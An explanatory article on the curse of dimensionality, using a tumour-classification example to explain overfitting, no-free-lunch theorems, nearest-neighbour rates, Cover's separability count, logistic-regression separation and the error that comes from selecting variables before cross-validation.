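# The curse of dimensionality with many variables and few samples, and when simple relationships make prediction possible

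## Predicting an outcome from many variables and few cases

The curse of dimensionality is a group of difficulties that arise when data have many variables. The best known in statistics and machine learning is that the more variables an analyst measures on each example, the more examples a prediction rule may need before it works on new ones. Research data often have many variables and few examples. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, called this the generic case: for many kinds of event, researchers can measure a great deal about each instance but observe few instances, as with the genes of patients who share a genetic disease.

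Suppose a hospital has tumour samples from 60 patients, 30 with each of two tumour types, and measurements of the activity of 10,000 genes in each sample. It wants a rule that predicts the next patient's tumour type from gene measurements alone. Each patient is a case, an example with measurements and a known outcome, so there are n = 60 cases. Each gene is a variable, also called a feature or predictor, so there are p = 10,000 variables. Some of the genes, perhaps only a handful, are relevant variables, which carry information about the tumour type. Nobody knows their number, s, in advance.

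A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to a class based on its variables. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each gene's activity by a weight, adds up the results and picks one tumour type if the total passes a threshold. Training means choosing the weights and the threshold from the 60 cases. The training error is the share of those 60 cases that the classifier gets wrong. The test error, which is the one that matters for future patients, is the share it gets wrong among new cases from the same source.

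A classifier's error on its training cases can be far from its error on new ones. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe an analyst who wants a linear classifier and has ten labelled photographs, five of cars and five of bicycles. One feature, such as the amount of red, will probably not separate the two groups. The analyst adds features until the separation is perfect, but the classifier may still fail badly on new photographs. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points, however they are labelled, unless all three lie on one line. In p dimensions the same holds for p + 1 points. Nine features are therefore enough to separate ten photographs, and 59 genes are enough to separate 60 patients, even if a coin toss decided the labels. With 10,000 genes, a training error of zero is practically guaranteed and gives no information about the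 tumours. Overfitting means a good fit to the training cases with poor results on new ones, while underfitting means a poor fit to both.

### The parts of the test error

The test error of any trained rule is the sum of three quantities:

test error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

The irreducible error is the error of the best possible rule that uses the given variables. The approximation error is the extra error of the best rule in the family the analyst has chosen, for example the best linear rule when the true boundary is curved. The estimation error is the further error from picking a rule from that family using finitely many cases.

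A small example shows how extra variables act on each part. It predicts a number instead of a class, because the parts are then easy to calculate. Let a tumour's growth score be

y = 2a + b + ab + noise

where a and b describe two genes, each +1 if active and −1 if inactive, independently and with equal chances. The noise has mean zero and variance 1. The analyst has 40 cases and fits a weighted sum of the chosen variables by least squares, that is, with the weights that make the squared errors on the training cases as small as possible. The product ab counts as a variable of its own once the analyst computes it and gives it a weight. The irrelevant variables are pure noise with variance 1. All errors are average squared errors, over many possible samples of 40 cases.

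| Variables in the rule | p | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Test error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| a, b, ab | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| a, b, ab and 20 irrelevant | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| a, b, ab and 30 irrelevant | 33 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.2 |

Measuring gene b lowers the irreducible error from 3 to 1. It also creates an approximation error, because a weighted sum of a and b cannot represent their joint effect. Adding the product of a and b removes this error. After that, further variables can only increase the test error, even though the training error keeps falling. The estimation error is approximately V · p/(n − p − 1), where V is the sum of the irreducible and approximation errors, and it grows without limit as p approaches n. With 33 variables the test error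 is 6.5, barely below the 7 from always predicting the average score. The estimation error depends on p relative to n, so with 4,000 cases the same 33 variables would add less than 0.01.

Statisticians often describe the same trade in terms of bias and variance. Imagine training the same method on many separate samples of 40 cases. For a given new case, the bias is the gap between the average of the resulting predictions and the best possible prediction. The variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

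test error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

averaged over new cases. In the last row of the table the bias is zero and the variance is 5.5. Now halve every fitted weight. The predictions become systematically too timid, which adds 1.5 in squared bias, but the variance drops to about 1.4 and the test error falls from 6.5 to 3.9. Halving the weights is a crude form of regularisation, a penalty or constraint that pulls a fitted rule towards a simpler one. For a classifier the sum of bias and variance is less tidy, because a badly estimated score costs nothing so long as it stays on the right side of the threshold. The split into irreducible, approximation and estimation error still holds.

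### Why some classification problems are hard

More cases reduce only the estimation error, so it helps to know what makes a particular problem difficult. In *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, Ho (2003) drew on work with Mitra Basu and traced the difficulty to ambiguous classes, complex boundaries, and samples too sparse for the number of dimensions.

Classes are ambiguous when the measured variables don't distinguish them. In many typefaces, the lower-case letter l and the numeral 1 have the same shape, and only the context distinguishes them. Classes can also be well defined but the measurements wrong for the purpose. For example, a seashell's shape may be enough to identify its species, but not which hand picked it up. No classifier using these variables can remove the resulting error, which is called irreducible error. The remedy is to measure something else.

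The boundary between two classes is a surface in the space of the variables, and it may be flat, curved or broken into many pieces. Ho measures its complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest algorithm that describes it. A flat boundary has a short description. If points are spread evenly and labeled at random, the boundary may have no description shorter than a list of every point with its label. A simple family of rules will have a large approximation error on such a problem, and a family rich enough to follow the boundary will have a large estimation error. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Ho uses geometric measures instead, such as how well the best single variable separates the classes.

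When the sample is sparse, a classifier's decisions away from the training cases are largely arbitrary. Sparsity also makes the other difficulties hard to judge. A class made of many isolated clusters can look simple if the sample misses most of them, and a flat boundary can look bent when only a few cases lie near it. Ho took 844 two-class problems from a public collection of data sets and found that a linear rule could separate the training cases perfectly in 452 of them. Some of these problems had as few as two training cases, and all had at least eight variables, so the separation may be automatic in some of the 452, as it is with the photographs.

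### Where the phrase comes from

The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined "the curse of dimensionality" with planning in mind, not prediction. His method of dynamic programming finds the best sequence of decisions by calculating the value of every state a system might reach. Bellman (1954) had already written of a "price of excessive dimensionality", which he attributed to "a demand for too much information", as Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2020) recall in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) quotes the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" from the preface to a 1956 technical report.

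*Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959) addresses the limits of computer memory at the time. If each variable can take 100 values, a table of a function's values needs a million entries for three variables, more than the computers of the day could hold, and ten billion for five. The paper proposes storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead. A polynomial of degree five in five variables has only 252 coefficients. This works only if the polynomial closely approximates the true function, and the paper's numerical test, which showed good agreement, had only one variable. Later remedies also assume that the function is simple, so that there is much less to learn about it.

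The phrase now covers several distinct things. Donoho lists optimizing, approximating and integrating a function. If all one knows is that the function does not change too abruptly, each of these tasks takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Donoho lists statistical estimation separately because its outcomes contain noise. Gorban and colleagues add the combinatorial explosion, in which p yes-or-no variables have 2^p combinations of values, and distance concentration, in which the distances between random points become nearly equal, so that a case's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) distinguishes distance concentration from volume concentration, which concerns where the volume of a space lies. In 500 dimensions, for example, more than 99% of a ball's volume is in the outer 1% of its radius.

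These geometric effects can also be useful. Gorban and colleagues report that, for 2.7 million random points from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability is above 99% that a simple linear rule can separate each point from all the others. They use this "blessing of dimensionality" to correct individual mistakes of a trained system without retraining it. For someone with data on only 60 patients, the same ease of separation is another reason to distrust a low training error.

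### What "simple" could mean

People often claim, based on the statistical form of the curse, that prediction from few cases is feasible only if the true relationship between the variables and the outcome is simple. Without any assumption about the relationship, the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody has that many cases, yet some predictions from many variables succeed, so something must limit the possible relationships in those problems.

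That "something" might be a simple relationship, but it might instead be a regularity in the variables themselves or knowledge from other data. The claim also becomes empty if we call a relationship simple whenever prediction works. To test it, we have to define "simple" beforehand, and there are at least four candidate definitions.

The most familiar simple relationship is one in which few variables matter. Of the 10,000 genes, perhaps five have non-zero weight. Such a relationship is called sparse, while one in which many or all of the variables have weight is called dense. According to Donoho, analysts typically think that only a few variables are relevant but don't know which ones.

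A relationship can be dense and still depend on little, if a few hidden factors drive the measurements. A hidden factor is an unmeasured quantity that moves many variables at once. The share of dividing cells in a tumour, for instance, could raise the activity of hundreds of genes together. With k factors h₁ to h_k, the activity of gene j is

x_j = λ_j1 h₁ + … + λ_jk h_k + noise

where the λ's record how strongly each factor acts on that gene. If the tumour type depends on the factors, the analyst has to learn about k quantities and not 10,000. The simplicity here is in the way the variables move together. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that data which appear high-dimensional may lie on a curve or a surface. The number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie is their intrinsic dimension.

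The third candidate allows every variable to matter and assumes no factors, but restricts how the variables combine. The outcome may depend on the genes only through one or two weighted sums, and it can be any function g of those sums. With one sum, this is y = g(w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p). Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of the variables. Alternatively, the relationship may be a sum of terms that each involve only one or two variables. The growth score above, with its terms 2a, b and ab, is an example.

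Last, a relationship may be simple in that it has a short description, which is Ho's measure for boundaries. This is the broadest meaning of simple, and it includes rules that no practical method could learn. Suppose an encryption program with a secret 128-bit key turned each patient's gene readings into a tumour type. The program and key would fit on a few pages. A few hundred cases would in principle be enough to identify the key, but no computer could try every possible key, and without the right one the labels would look random.

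Description length gives a rough idea of how complex a rule the data from 60 patients can support. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five genes out of 10,000, so specifying one choice takes about 60 bits. The patients' tumour types supply at most 60 bits, one for each patient, and the weights of the five genes must also be estimated from the same data. A table with a separate entry for every pattern of 10,000 active or inactive genes would take 2^10,000 bits.

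## Why prediction without assumptions needs exponentially many cases

Suppose the hospital from the tumour example measures only 20 genes and records each as active or inactive. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and either tumour type could go with each one. Sixty patients cover at most 60 combinations. If all combinations are equally common, 1,000 patients cover about 0.1% of them, and covering half would take about 727,000 patients. Each extra gene doubles the number of patients needed.

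A new patient will therefore almost always have a combination missing from the records. A doctor might predict the same tumour type as that of an earlier patient who differs in only one gene, but the records don't guarantee that similar patients tend to have similar tumours. If the type depended on whether the number of active genes is odd or even, changing one gene would always change the type, and the doctor would be wrong every time. Unless the doctor assumes some resemblance between cases, the outcomes for 60 combinations carry no information about the other 1,048,516.

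### The no-free-lunch theorems

Results known as no-free-lunch theorems make this exact. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple one by counting. Suppose there are M possible combinations, each with one fixed outcome out of k classes, and an analyst has seen the outcomes of n of them. Exactly k^(M−n) rules fit these observations. On any unseen combination, those rules split evenly among the classes, with exactly k^(M−n−1) of them, a share of 1/k, predicting each class.

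With three genes, for example, there are eight combinations. If the hospital has seen five of them, eight rules fit the data, one for each way of filling in the three missing tumour types. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those three, it makes no mistakes under one rule, one mistake under three rules, two mistakes under three, and three mistakes under the last. The average is 1.5 mistakes out of 3, the same as for tossing a coin. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives the general result that, for any level of error, all algorithms have that error in the same number of situations.

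The best-known version, in Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), counts errors only on combinations outside the training cases, scores each prediction as right or wrong, and gives every possible relationship equal weight. Leaving out the training combinations changes little with 20 genes, because new patients almost never repeat an old combination. The scoring matters more, because Wolpert found that some algorithms do better than others on average under squared error. But an algorithm can have this advantage without learning anything from the cases. If all growth scores from 0 to 10 are equally likely, for instance, always predicting 5 beats always predicting 0.

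In another version of the theorem, which does not average over relationships, every algorithm has some task on which it will probably do badly although another algorithm would be perfect, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A short calculation shows how many cases are needed to rule this out. Suppose the hospital has fewer than 524,288 cases, half the number of combinations, and all combinations are equally common. At least half of all new patients then have an unseen combination, and on average over all relationships the algorithm gets half of those wrong. Its average test error is therefore at least 25%, so its expected test error must be at least that high for at least one relationship. The same holds for any algorithm with p yes/no variables and fewer than 2^(p−1) cases.

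Learning theory expresses this limit through the VC dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. The number of cases needed for a guarantee that holds for every source of data grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which is p + 1 for linear rules on p variables. The family of all rules has no finite VC dimension when variables can take infinitely many values, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) derives the no-free-lunch theorem from this.

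### Whether real relationships are like random ones

Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorems but think they have little bearing on practice, because almost all the relationships in Wolpert's average are patternless, while real relationships have patterns. Like Ho, they measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, but they apply it to lists of labels. At most one in 524,288 random lists of yes/no labels has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the list itself.

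They tested real data by compressing the labels. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the labels can be recovered from the variables, the classifier and a list of corrections. The corrections take about 0.47 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for storing each label directly, which saves about 5,300 bits for 10,000 labels. If the classifier can be described in fewer bits than that, the labels have a pattern that random labels almost never have. Small neural networks compressed the labels of most of the tables the team tried, and image networks did the same for two standard photograph collections. The team also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained a network designed for photographs on them. It predicted well even though the tables had no spatial structure.

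This is good evidence that many large data sets are far from random, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of data from 60 patients. Even a perfect classifier could shorten the description of those data by no more than the 60 bits in the patients' labels, and describing almost any trained network takes far more than 60 bits.

Knowing that real relationships are not random also does not show that a particular algorithm will work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that an algorithm does well only so far as its biases match the relationships that actually occur. If one scientist uses cross-validation to choose the method that predicts best on cases held out from training, and another chooses the method that predicts worst, the second does better as often as the first over all possible relationships. Hardly anyone would follow the second scientist,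 so hardly anyone treats all relationships as equally likely, but according to Wolpert nobody has formalised the assumption that people make instead. Goldblum and colleagues offer a partial answer with their finding that language models are strongly biased towards simple sequences even before training, so the models' bias is at least in the same direction as the patterns in the data.

What counts as simple is open to dispute. Ebtekar and colleagues consider an unknown rule that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0, as the rule that leaves every number unchanged does. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, fits just as well and turns 0 into 9. Each rule belongs to a family of only 361 rules, so an analyst who wants a small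 family to avoid overfitting could choose either family. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help if every sequence of problems is equally likely, because the same counting applies to the sequence, so the analyst has to start with some preference that does not come from the data.

### Learning from nearby cases

One modest assumption is that similar cases have similar outcomes. The nearest-neighbour method applies this assumption directly. To predict a new patient's outcome, it finds the k most similar earlier patients and predicts their most common outcome, or the average if the outcome is a number. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea back to at least the 11th century.

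If k grows with n, but more slowly, the method's test error approaches the irreducible error for any distribution of the data. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) credits this finding to a series of results that began with the statistician Charles Stone. These results do not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because they concern what happens as n grows without limit and do not guarantee how quickly the error falls.

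The speed depends on how far the method must search to find enough neighbours. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over a cube in which each of p variables runs from 0 to 1. A box that covers a fraction r of every variable's range then contains a fraction r^p of the cases. With 10 variables, a box containing 1% of the cases must cover 0.01^(1/10), or about 63%, of each variable's range.

| Variables (p) | Range of each variable needed to capture 1% of cases | Range needed to capture 10% |
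|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 22% | 46% |
| 10 | 63% | 79% |
| 100 | 95% | 98% |

Patients in a box that covers 63% of every gene's range may have little in common, so their average outcome predicts any one patient's outcome poorly. A smaller box contains too few patients. With 10 genes, a box that covers 10% of each gene's range contains, on average, one patient in ten billion.

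### When all distances are nearly equal

Distance concentration can also make it matter less which cases are nearest. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) cites a 1999 paper by Beyer and colleagues as showing that this can happen under broad conditions. If the relative spread of the distances (their typical variation divided by their average) shrinks to zero as p grows while n stays fixed, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches one.

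Independent variables, each evenly spread from 0 to 1, meet this condition. Each variable adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two cases, so the average squared distance grows in proportion to p, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √p. The standard deviation of the distances from a given case is about 0.55/√p of their average, which is 17% for 10 variables and 0.55% for 10,000. Among 60 patients with 10,000 genes that varied this way, the most distant patient would be less than 3% farther away than the nearest.

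Small differences in distance could still be useful if they came from the relevant genes. But if five of the 10,000 genes are relevant, their contribution to the squared distance typically varies by about 0.4 from one earlier patient to the next, while the contribution of the other 9,995 varies by about 18. The irrelevant genes then almost entirely determine which patient is nearest.

Correlated variables can escape, because the calculation relies on many independent contributions averaging out. Suppose that every gene instead follows a single hidden factor h, plus independent noise of variance v. The squared distance between two patients is then roughly

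p · [(h − h′)² + 2v]

where h and h′ are the two patients' values of the factor. Both terms grow in proportion to p, so the relative spread stops shrinking, and the nearest patients are the ones with similar values of h. Classes that form well-separated clusters escape in a similar way. Correlation between a few genes at a time is not enough, since thousands of nearly independent groups remain and their contributions still average out. McCormick notes that real measurements with many variables rarely fill the space available to them, so calculations with independent variables can exaggerate the problem.

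The difficulty of finding neighbours is also different from the difficulty of predicting from them. Pestov (2011), in *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse*, cites growing evidence that the curse fundamentally affects exact nearest-neighbour search and asks whether it must affect the classifier too. Pestov's answer depends on the level of analysis. For example, a classifier that uses only approximate neighbours can still approach the irreducible error as n grows.

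### The best possible rate for smooth relationships

Stone's 1982 work measures how much the assumption of similar outcomes for nearby cases can achieve. It describes the strength of the assumption by a smoothness b. With b = 1, the outcome changes at most in proportion to the distance between cases. With b = 2, the same is true of its slope, and higher values restrict further derivatives. For functions of smoothness b in p variables, the minimax rate, the speed at which the worst-case error of the best possible method falls as n grows, is

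squared error ≈ n^(−2b/(2b+p))

This is the error on top of the noise in the outcomes.

The exponent in Stone's rate comes from balancing bias against variance. One can divide the space into boxes of side h and estimate the function separately in each, with a plain average if b = 1 and a polynomial if b is larger. The function varies within each box, so the estimate can be off by about h^b, for a squared bias of about h^(2b). About n·h^p cases fall in each box, so the variance is about 1/(n·h^p). Smaller boxes reduce the bias but increase the variance. The best compromise makes the squared bias and the variance about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2b+p)), and substituting this h into h^(2b) gives Stone's rate.

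No other method has a better rate, for much the same reason that nobody can fill in the table of gene combinations. A function can have a small bump in every box, each pointing up or down and no higher than smoothness b allows. With boxes of the size above, the noisy cases in a box are too few to show reliably which way its bump points, and cases in other boxes give no information about it. Any method therefore gets a fixed share of the bumps wrong, on average over all such functions.

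With all constants set to one, a squared error of 0.01 requires

n = 100 · 10^(p/b)

The 10^(p/b) is the number of boxes, and 100 is the number of cases in each.

| Variables (p) | Cases needed if b = 1 | Cases needed if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 160 |
| 10 | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10^22 | 10^6 |
| 100 | 10^102 | 10^22 |

Smoothness helps a great deal, but to keep n constant it would have to rise in proportion to the number of variables. The figures for b = 5 are also optimistic, because the real constants depend on b and p. A polynomial of degree below five in 10 variables has 1,001 coefficients, according to the formula in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026), and the 100 cases in a box cannot determine that many.

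Stone showed that no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for every function of smoothness b in p variables. A particular function of this smoothness may still be easy to learn, and a narrower class of functions may have a much faster rate. Narrower classes include functions with few relevant variables, functions on data of low intrinsic dimension, and functions built from simpler functions of a few variables each. An analyst who assumes the function belongs to one of these classes loses the guarantee for functions outside it.

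The rate also describes large samples, and a learning curve may look different early on. Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Two Phases of Scaling Laws for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that the error of nearest-neighbour classifiers can fall quickly at first, with only a polynomial dependence on the dimension, and then slowly, with an exponential dependence. Fast early progress therefore doesn't prove that more cases will keep helping at the same pace.

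### Whether machine learning has broken the curse

The statistician Leo Breiman thought the usual warnings about many variables were overdone. He wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that dimensionality "can be a blessing", because each variable, and each combination of variables, may contain a little information. He advised adding functions of the variables where others would remove variables. Starting with 30 variables and adding all their products up to the fourth degree gives about 40,000. A support vector machine then finds the flat boundary that is as far as possible from the training cases on both sides. One such machine, using products of up to four pixels, separated a training set of handwritten ZIP code digits perfectly and had a test error of 4.1%.

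Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, dispute the belief that methods of this kind have broken the curse. Their paper is mainly about missing data and uses the curse to illustrate misplaced confidence in machine learning. They quote Breiman's statement that the theory assumes only that the cases come independently from the same unknown source. They contrast this with more recent work that explains the success of deep learning by assuming that the true function is made of parts that each have few inputs. Ohad Shamir wrote of one such result that "we have replaced a 'curse of dimensionality' effect with a 'curse of sparsity'".

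Dominitz and Manski are right about the mathematics. Independent cases from one source let an analyst estimate a rule's test error, but they can't be what makes the error small, because Stone's bound already assumes them. Dominitz and Manski also say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The compression results of Goldblum and colleagues are evidence against that view, at least for the data sets they used.

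Breiman's account of support vector machines includes a condition for the blessing of dimensionality. The expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n − 1. Support vectors are the training cases that lie closest to the boundary and fix its position. With 60 patients and an average of three support vectors, the limit is about 5%. With an average of 30, it is 51%, which is no better than guessing. The formula does not include the number of variables, so using 10,000 genes does not raise this limit if a few patients are enough to fix the boundary. Breiman warned, though, that the number of support vectors rises with the number of variables, and that the error becomes large if the boundary gets too complex.

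Most of Breiman's examples had hundreds or thousands of cases, but the one closest to the hospital's problem had 81 lymphoma samples in three classes, with 4,682 genes. Breiman used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the class, and reported a low error rate without giving a figure. Smoothness alone could not explain this success, because even with b = 5 the formula above requires about 10^938 cases. If the error rate was indeed low, the relationship between these genes and the type of lymphoma must be much simpler than smoothness requires.

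## Why accuracy measured on a small sample can mislead

Breiman's reported low error rate for lymphoma came from 81 patients. An error rate estimated from so few cases can be off by several percentage points by chance alone, and by tens of points if the test cases influenced the choice of prediction rule. Any claim of accurate prediction from a small sample depends on an error rate that could be wrong in these ways.

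### How easily a linear rule fits random labels

The training error is the least trustworthy number, because a linear classifier with n − 1 variables can fit any labelling of n cases, as with the ten photographs. With fewer variables it can fit some labellings but not others, and in 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many. The count requires that the cases don't line up by accident. With two variables, for example, no three cases may lie on one line. A linear rule with p variables and a threshold can then fit

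C(n, p) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p) ]

of the 2^n possible labellings, where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n − 1.

For four cases with two variables, which are four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners differ. A third variable adds one more term to the sum and raises the count to 16.

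The formula comes from adding one case at a time. Each of the C(n, p) labellings that a flat boundary can produce on n cases extends to at least one labelling of n + 1 cases. It extends to two when the boundary can pass through the new case, because a tiny shift then puts that case on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point has the same effect as removing one variable, so C(n, p−1) labellings extend to two. Hence C(n+1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p−1), and applying this repeatedly gives Cover's sum.

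Dividing by 2^n gives the probability that a linear rule can perfectly separate n cases labeled by coin tosses. This equals the probability of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The probabilities for 60 patients are below.

| Genes in the rule | Probability of perfect separation with coin-toss labels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 29 | 50% |
| 35 | 94% |
| 40 | 99.8% |
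| 59 or more | 100% |

The probability is one half when n = 2(p + 1), or roughly 2p. It changes more sharply around this point as the sample grows. With 600 patients and 250 genes, the same ratio as 60 patients and 25 genes, the probability is 0.003%.

A teacher of pattern recognition writes on the website 37steps about using Cover's result for 25 years to warn students against having many variables relative to the sample size. A rule of thumb in the field was to keep at most half as many variables as cases. The teacher dropped the argument after neural networks and support vector machines broke this rule and still predicted well. Cover's count, like the no-free-lunch theorems, treats all labellings as equally likely, which they are not in real problems. A perfect fit can go with good predictions, for instance when many variables reflect a few hidden factors. But a rule with 40 genes would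 almost certainly also have fitted 60 cases labelled by coin toss, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict well.

### Perfect separation in logistic regression

Perfect separation does more damage when the rule has to give probabilities. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p))

The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If a flat boundary separates the training cases perfectly, no such weights exist. Doubling all the weights of a separating rule always moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label, so the weights grow without limit and the predictions approach complete certainty for every patient.

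Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens for normally distributed variables, in the limit where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. If the labels are coin tosses, separation sets in at p/n = 1/2, as Cover had found. If the variables carry real information, it sets in earlier. The labels then already agree mostly with one direction in the data, and the other variables have fewer exceptions to accommodate. For two equally common classes, the threshold for p/n is

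h = the minimum over t of E[ (tV − Z)₊² ]

Here E is an average, Z is a standard normal variable, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. V is the label (+1 or −1) times the true weighted sum, which is scaled to have variance 1. With no signal, V is negative as often as positive, and the minimum is 1/2, at t = 0. A signal makes V mostly positive, so a negative t lowers the minimum below 1/2.

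If the true weighted sum has a standard deviation of 2, the best possible rule is right about 78% of the time, and the threshold is about 0.345 genes per patient, or about 21 genes for 60 patients. Finding a linear rule with 25 genes that separates the patients is weak evidence of a signal, because it would happen in only 15% of coin-toss samples.

Unequal classes also lower the threshold. Candès and Sur put it at 0.255 variables per case when 90% of cases belong to one class and the variables carry no information. In their simulations with 4,000 cases, maximum-likelihood weights existed in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in no run with a ratio above 0.28.

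These thresholds hold in the limit of large samples with a signal of fixed strength. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, proved a version for samples of any size. For normally distributed variables, the number of cases needed for the weights to exist with probability 1 − δ is, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ B · (p + log(1/δ))

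where B is the signal strength, the length of the vector of true weights (or e, about 2.7, if that is larger). With that many cases, the predicted probabilities are also about as accurate as the classical theory for very large samples promises. Their excess error, measured by logarithmic loss, is at most a constant times (p + log(1/δ))/n.

A stronger signal requires more cases because it makes the size of the weights harder to estimate, and the probabilities depend on that size. It also makes the direction of the boundary easier to find, which is enough for classification. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't show whether 60 patients are enough for a given set of genes. The normal distribution is also a favourable case. With yes/no variables, Chardon and colleagues found that the same behaviour may hold only for weak signals, depending on how the true weights are spread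 over the variables.

### Chance correlations

An analyst with 10,000 genes will often begin by keeping only those that correlate best with the tumour type. An irrelevant gene has a true correlation of zero, but its correlation in a sample of n cases scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 cases. The probability that it exceeds c/√n falls roughly as e^(−c²/2). Among p independent irrelevant variables, about one will therefore exceed the c for which p · e^(−c²/2) = 1. Solving for c gives

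largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 log p / n)

with natural logarithms. For 5,000 variables and 50 cases this is 0.58. The approximation runs a little high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.5. In a study of one variable, a correlation of 0.5 in 50 cases would be strong evidence, because chance produces one that large only about once in 5,000 studies. An analyst who looks at 5,000 variables should expect to see one.

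The largest chance correlation grows slowly with the number of variables, because that number enters the formula through its logarithm. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 variables raises the formula's value only from 0.58 to 0.66. But halving the largest chance correlation takes four times as many cases.

Irrelevant genes that correlate with the tumour type by chance can displace relevant ones from the hospital's shortlist. Suppose a relevant gene has a true correlation of 0.4 with the tumour type. Among 10,000 irrelevant genes measured on 60 patients, about 15 would have a correlation at least that strong by chance if they varied independently. A shortlist of 20 could then consist mostly of irrelevant genes, and a second hospital with 60 other patients would produce a very different list.

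Research groups studying the same cancers have published gene lists with very few genes in common. *Feature Selection from High-Dimensional Data with Very Low Sample Size* (Kuncheva, Matthews and colleagues, 2020) cites a calculation by Ein-Dor and co-workers that even moderate agreement between two such lists would require thousands of patients. It also notes that a later paper disputes the calculation's statistical assumptions.

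### Selecting variables before testing the rule

Chance correlations do the most harm when they distort the estimate of a rule's error. With few cases, analysts usually estimate the test error by cross-validation. They split the cases into parts called folds, often 10, train a rule on all but one fold, and test it on the fold they left out. They repeat this until every fold has served as the test set, then average the errors. When each fold is a single case, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. The estimate is valid only if the left-out cases played no part in any step of building the rule, including the choice of variables.

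The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* includes a simulation of selecting variables before cross-validation, which Muandet and Vreeken go through for students in *Generalization*. The data have 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 normally distributed variables, all independent of the class, so every classifier has a test error of 50%. The analyst picks the 100 variables that correlate best with the class across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only those 100. Over 50 repetitions, the average estimated error is 3%.

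The estimate is so low because the selection picked variables that happen to differ between the classes in these 50 cases. The best 100 of 5,000 noise variables have correlations of about 0.37 with the class in the sample, and the class averages on each differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. Over 100 variables, this puts the centres of the two classes about 0.8 · √100, or eight, standard deviations apart. A left-out case helped to choose the variables, so it too lies on its own class's side, and its nearest neighbour nearly always has the same label. In random groups of 10 of the 50 cases, the selected variables had an average correlation of 0.28 with the class, whereas in 10 new cases the average would be zero.

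The correct procedure repeats the selection inside the cross-validation:

1. Split the cases into folds and set one fold aside.
2. Using only the remaining folds, compute the correlations, choose the 100 best variables and train the classifier.
3. Test the classifier on the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for every other fold and average the errors.

On the simulated data this gives about 50%, as it should. Each round will choose a different list of variables, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than any one list. The analyst can then run the procedure once more on all the cases to get the final rule. Selection that ignores the labels, such as keeping the variables that vary most, can safely come before the split. Methods that select variables while fitting the weights, such as the lasso, need the same care because the analyst usually tunes them on the data.

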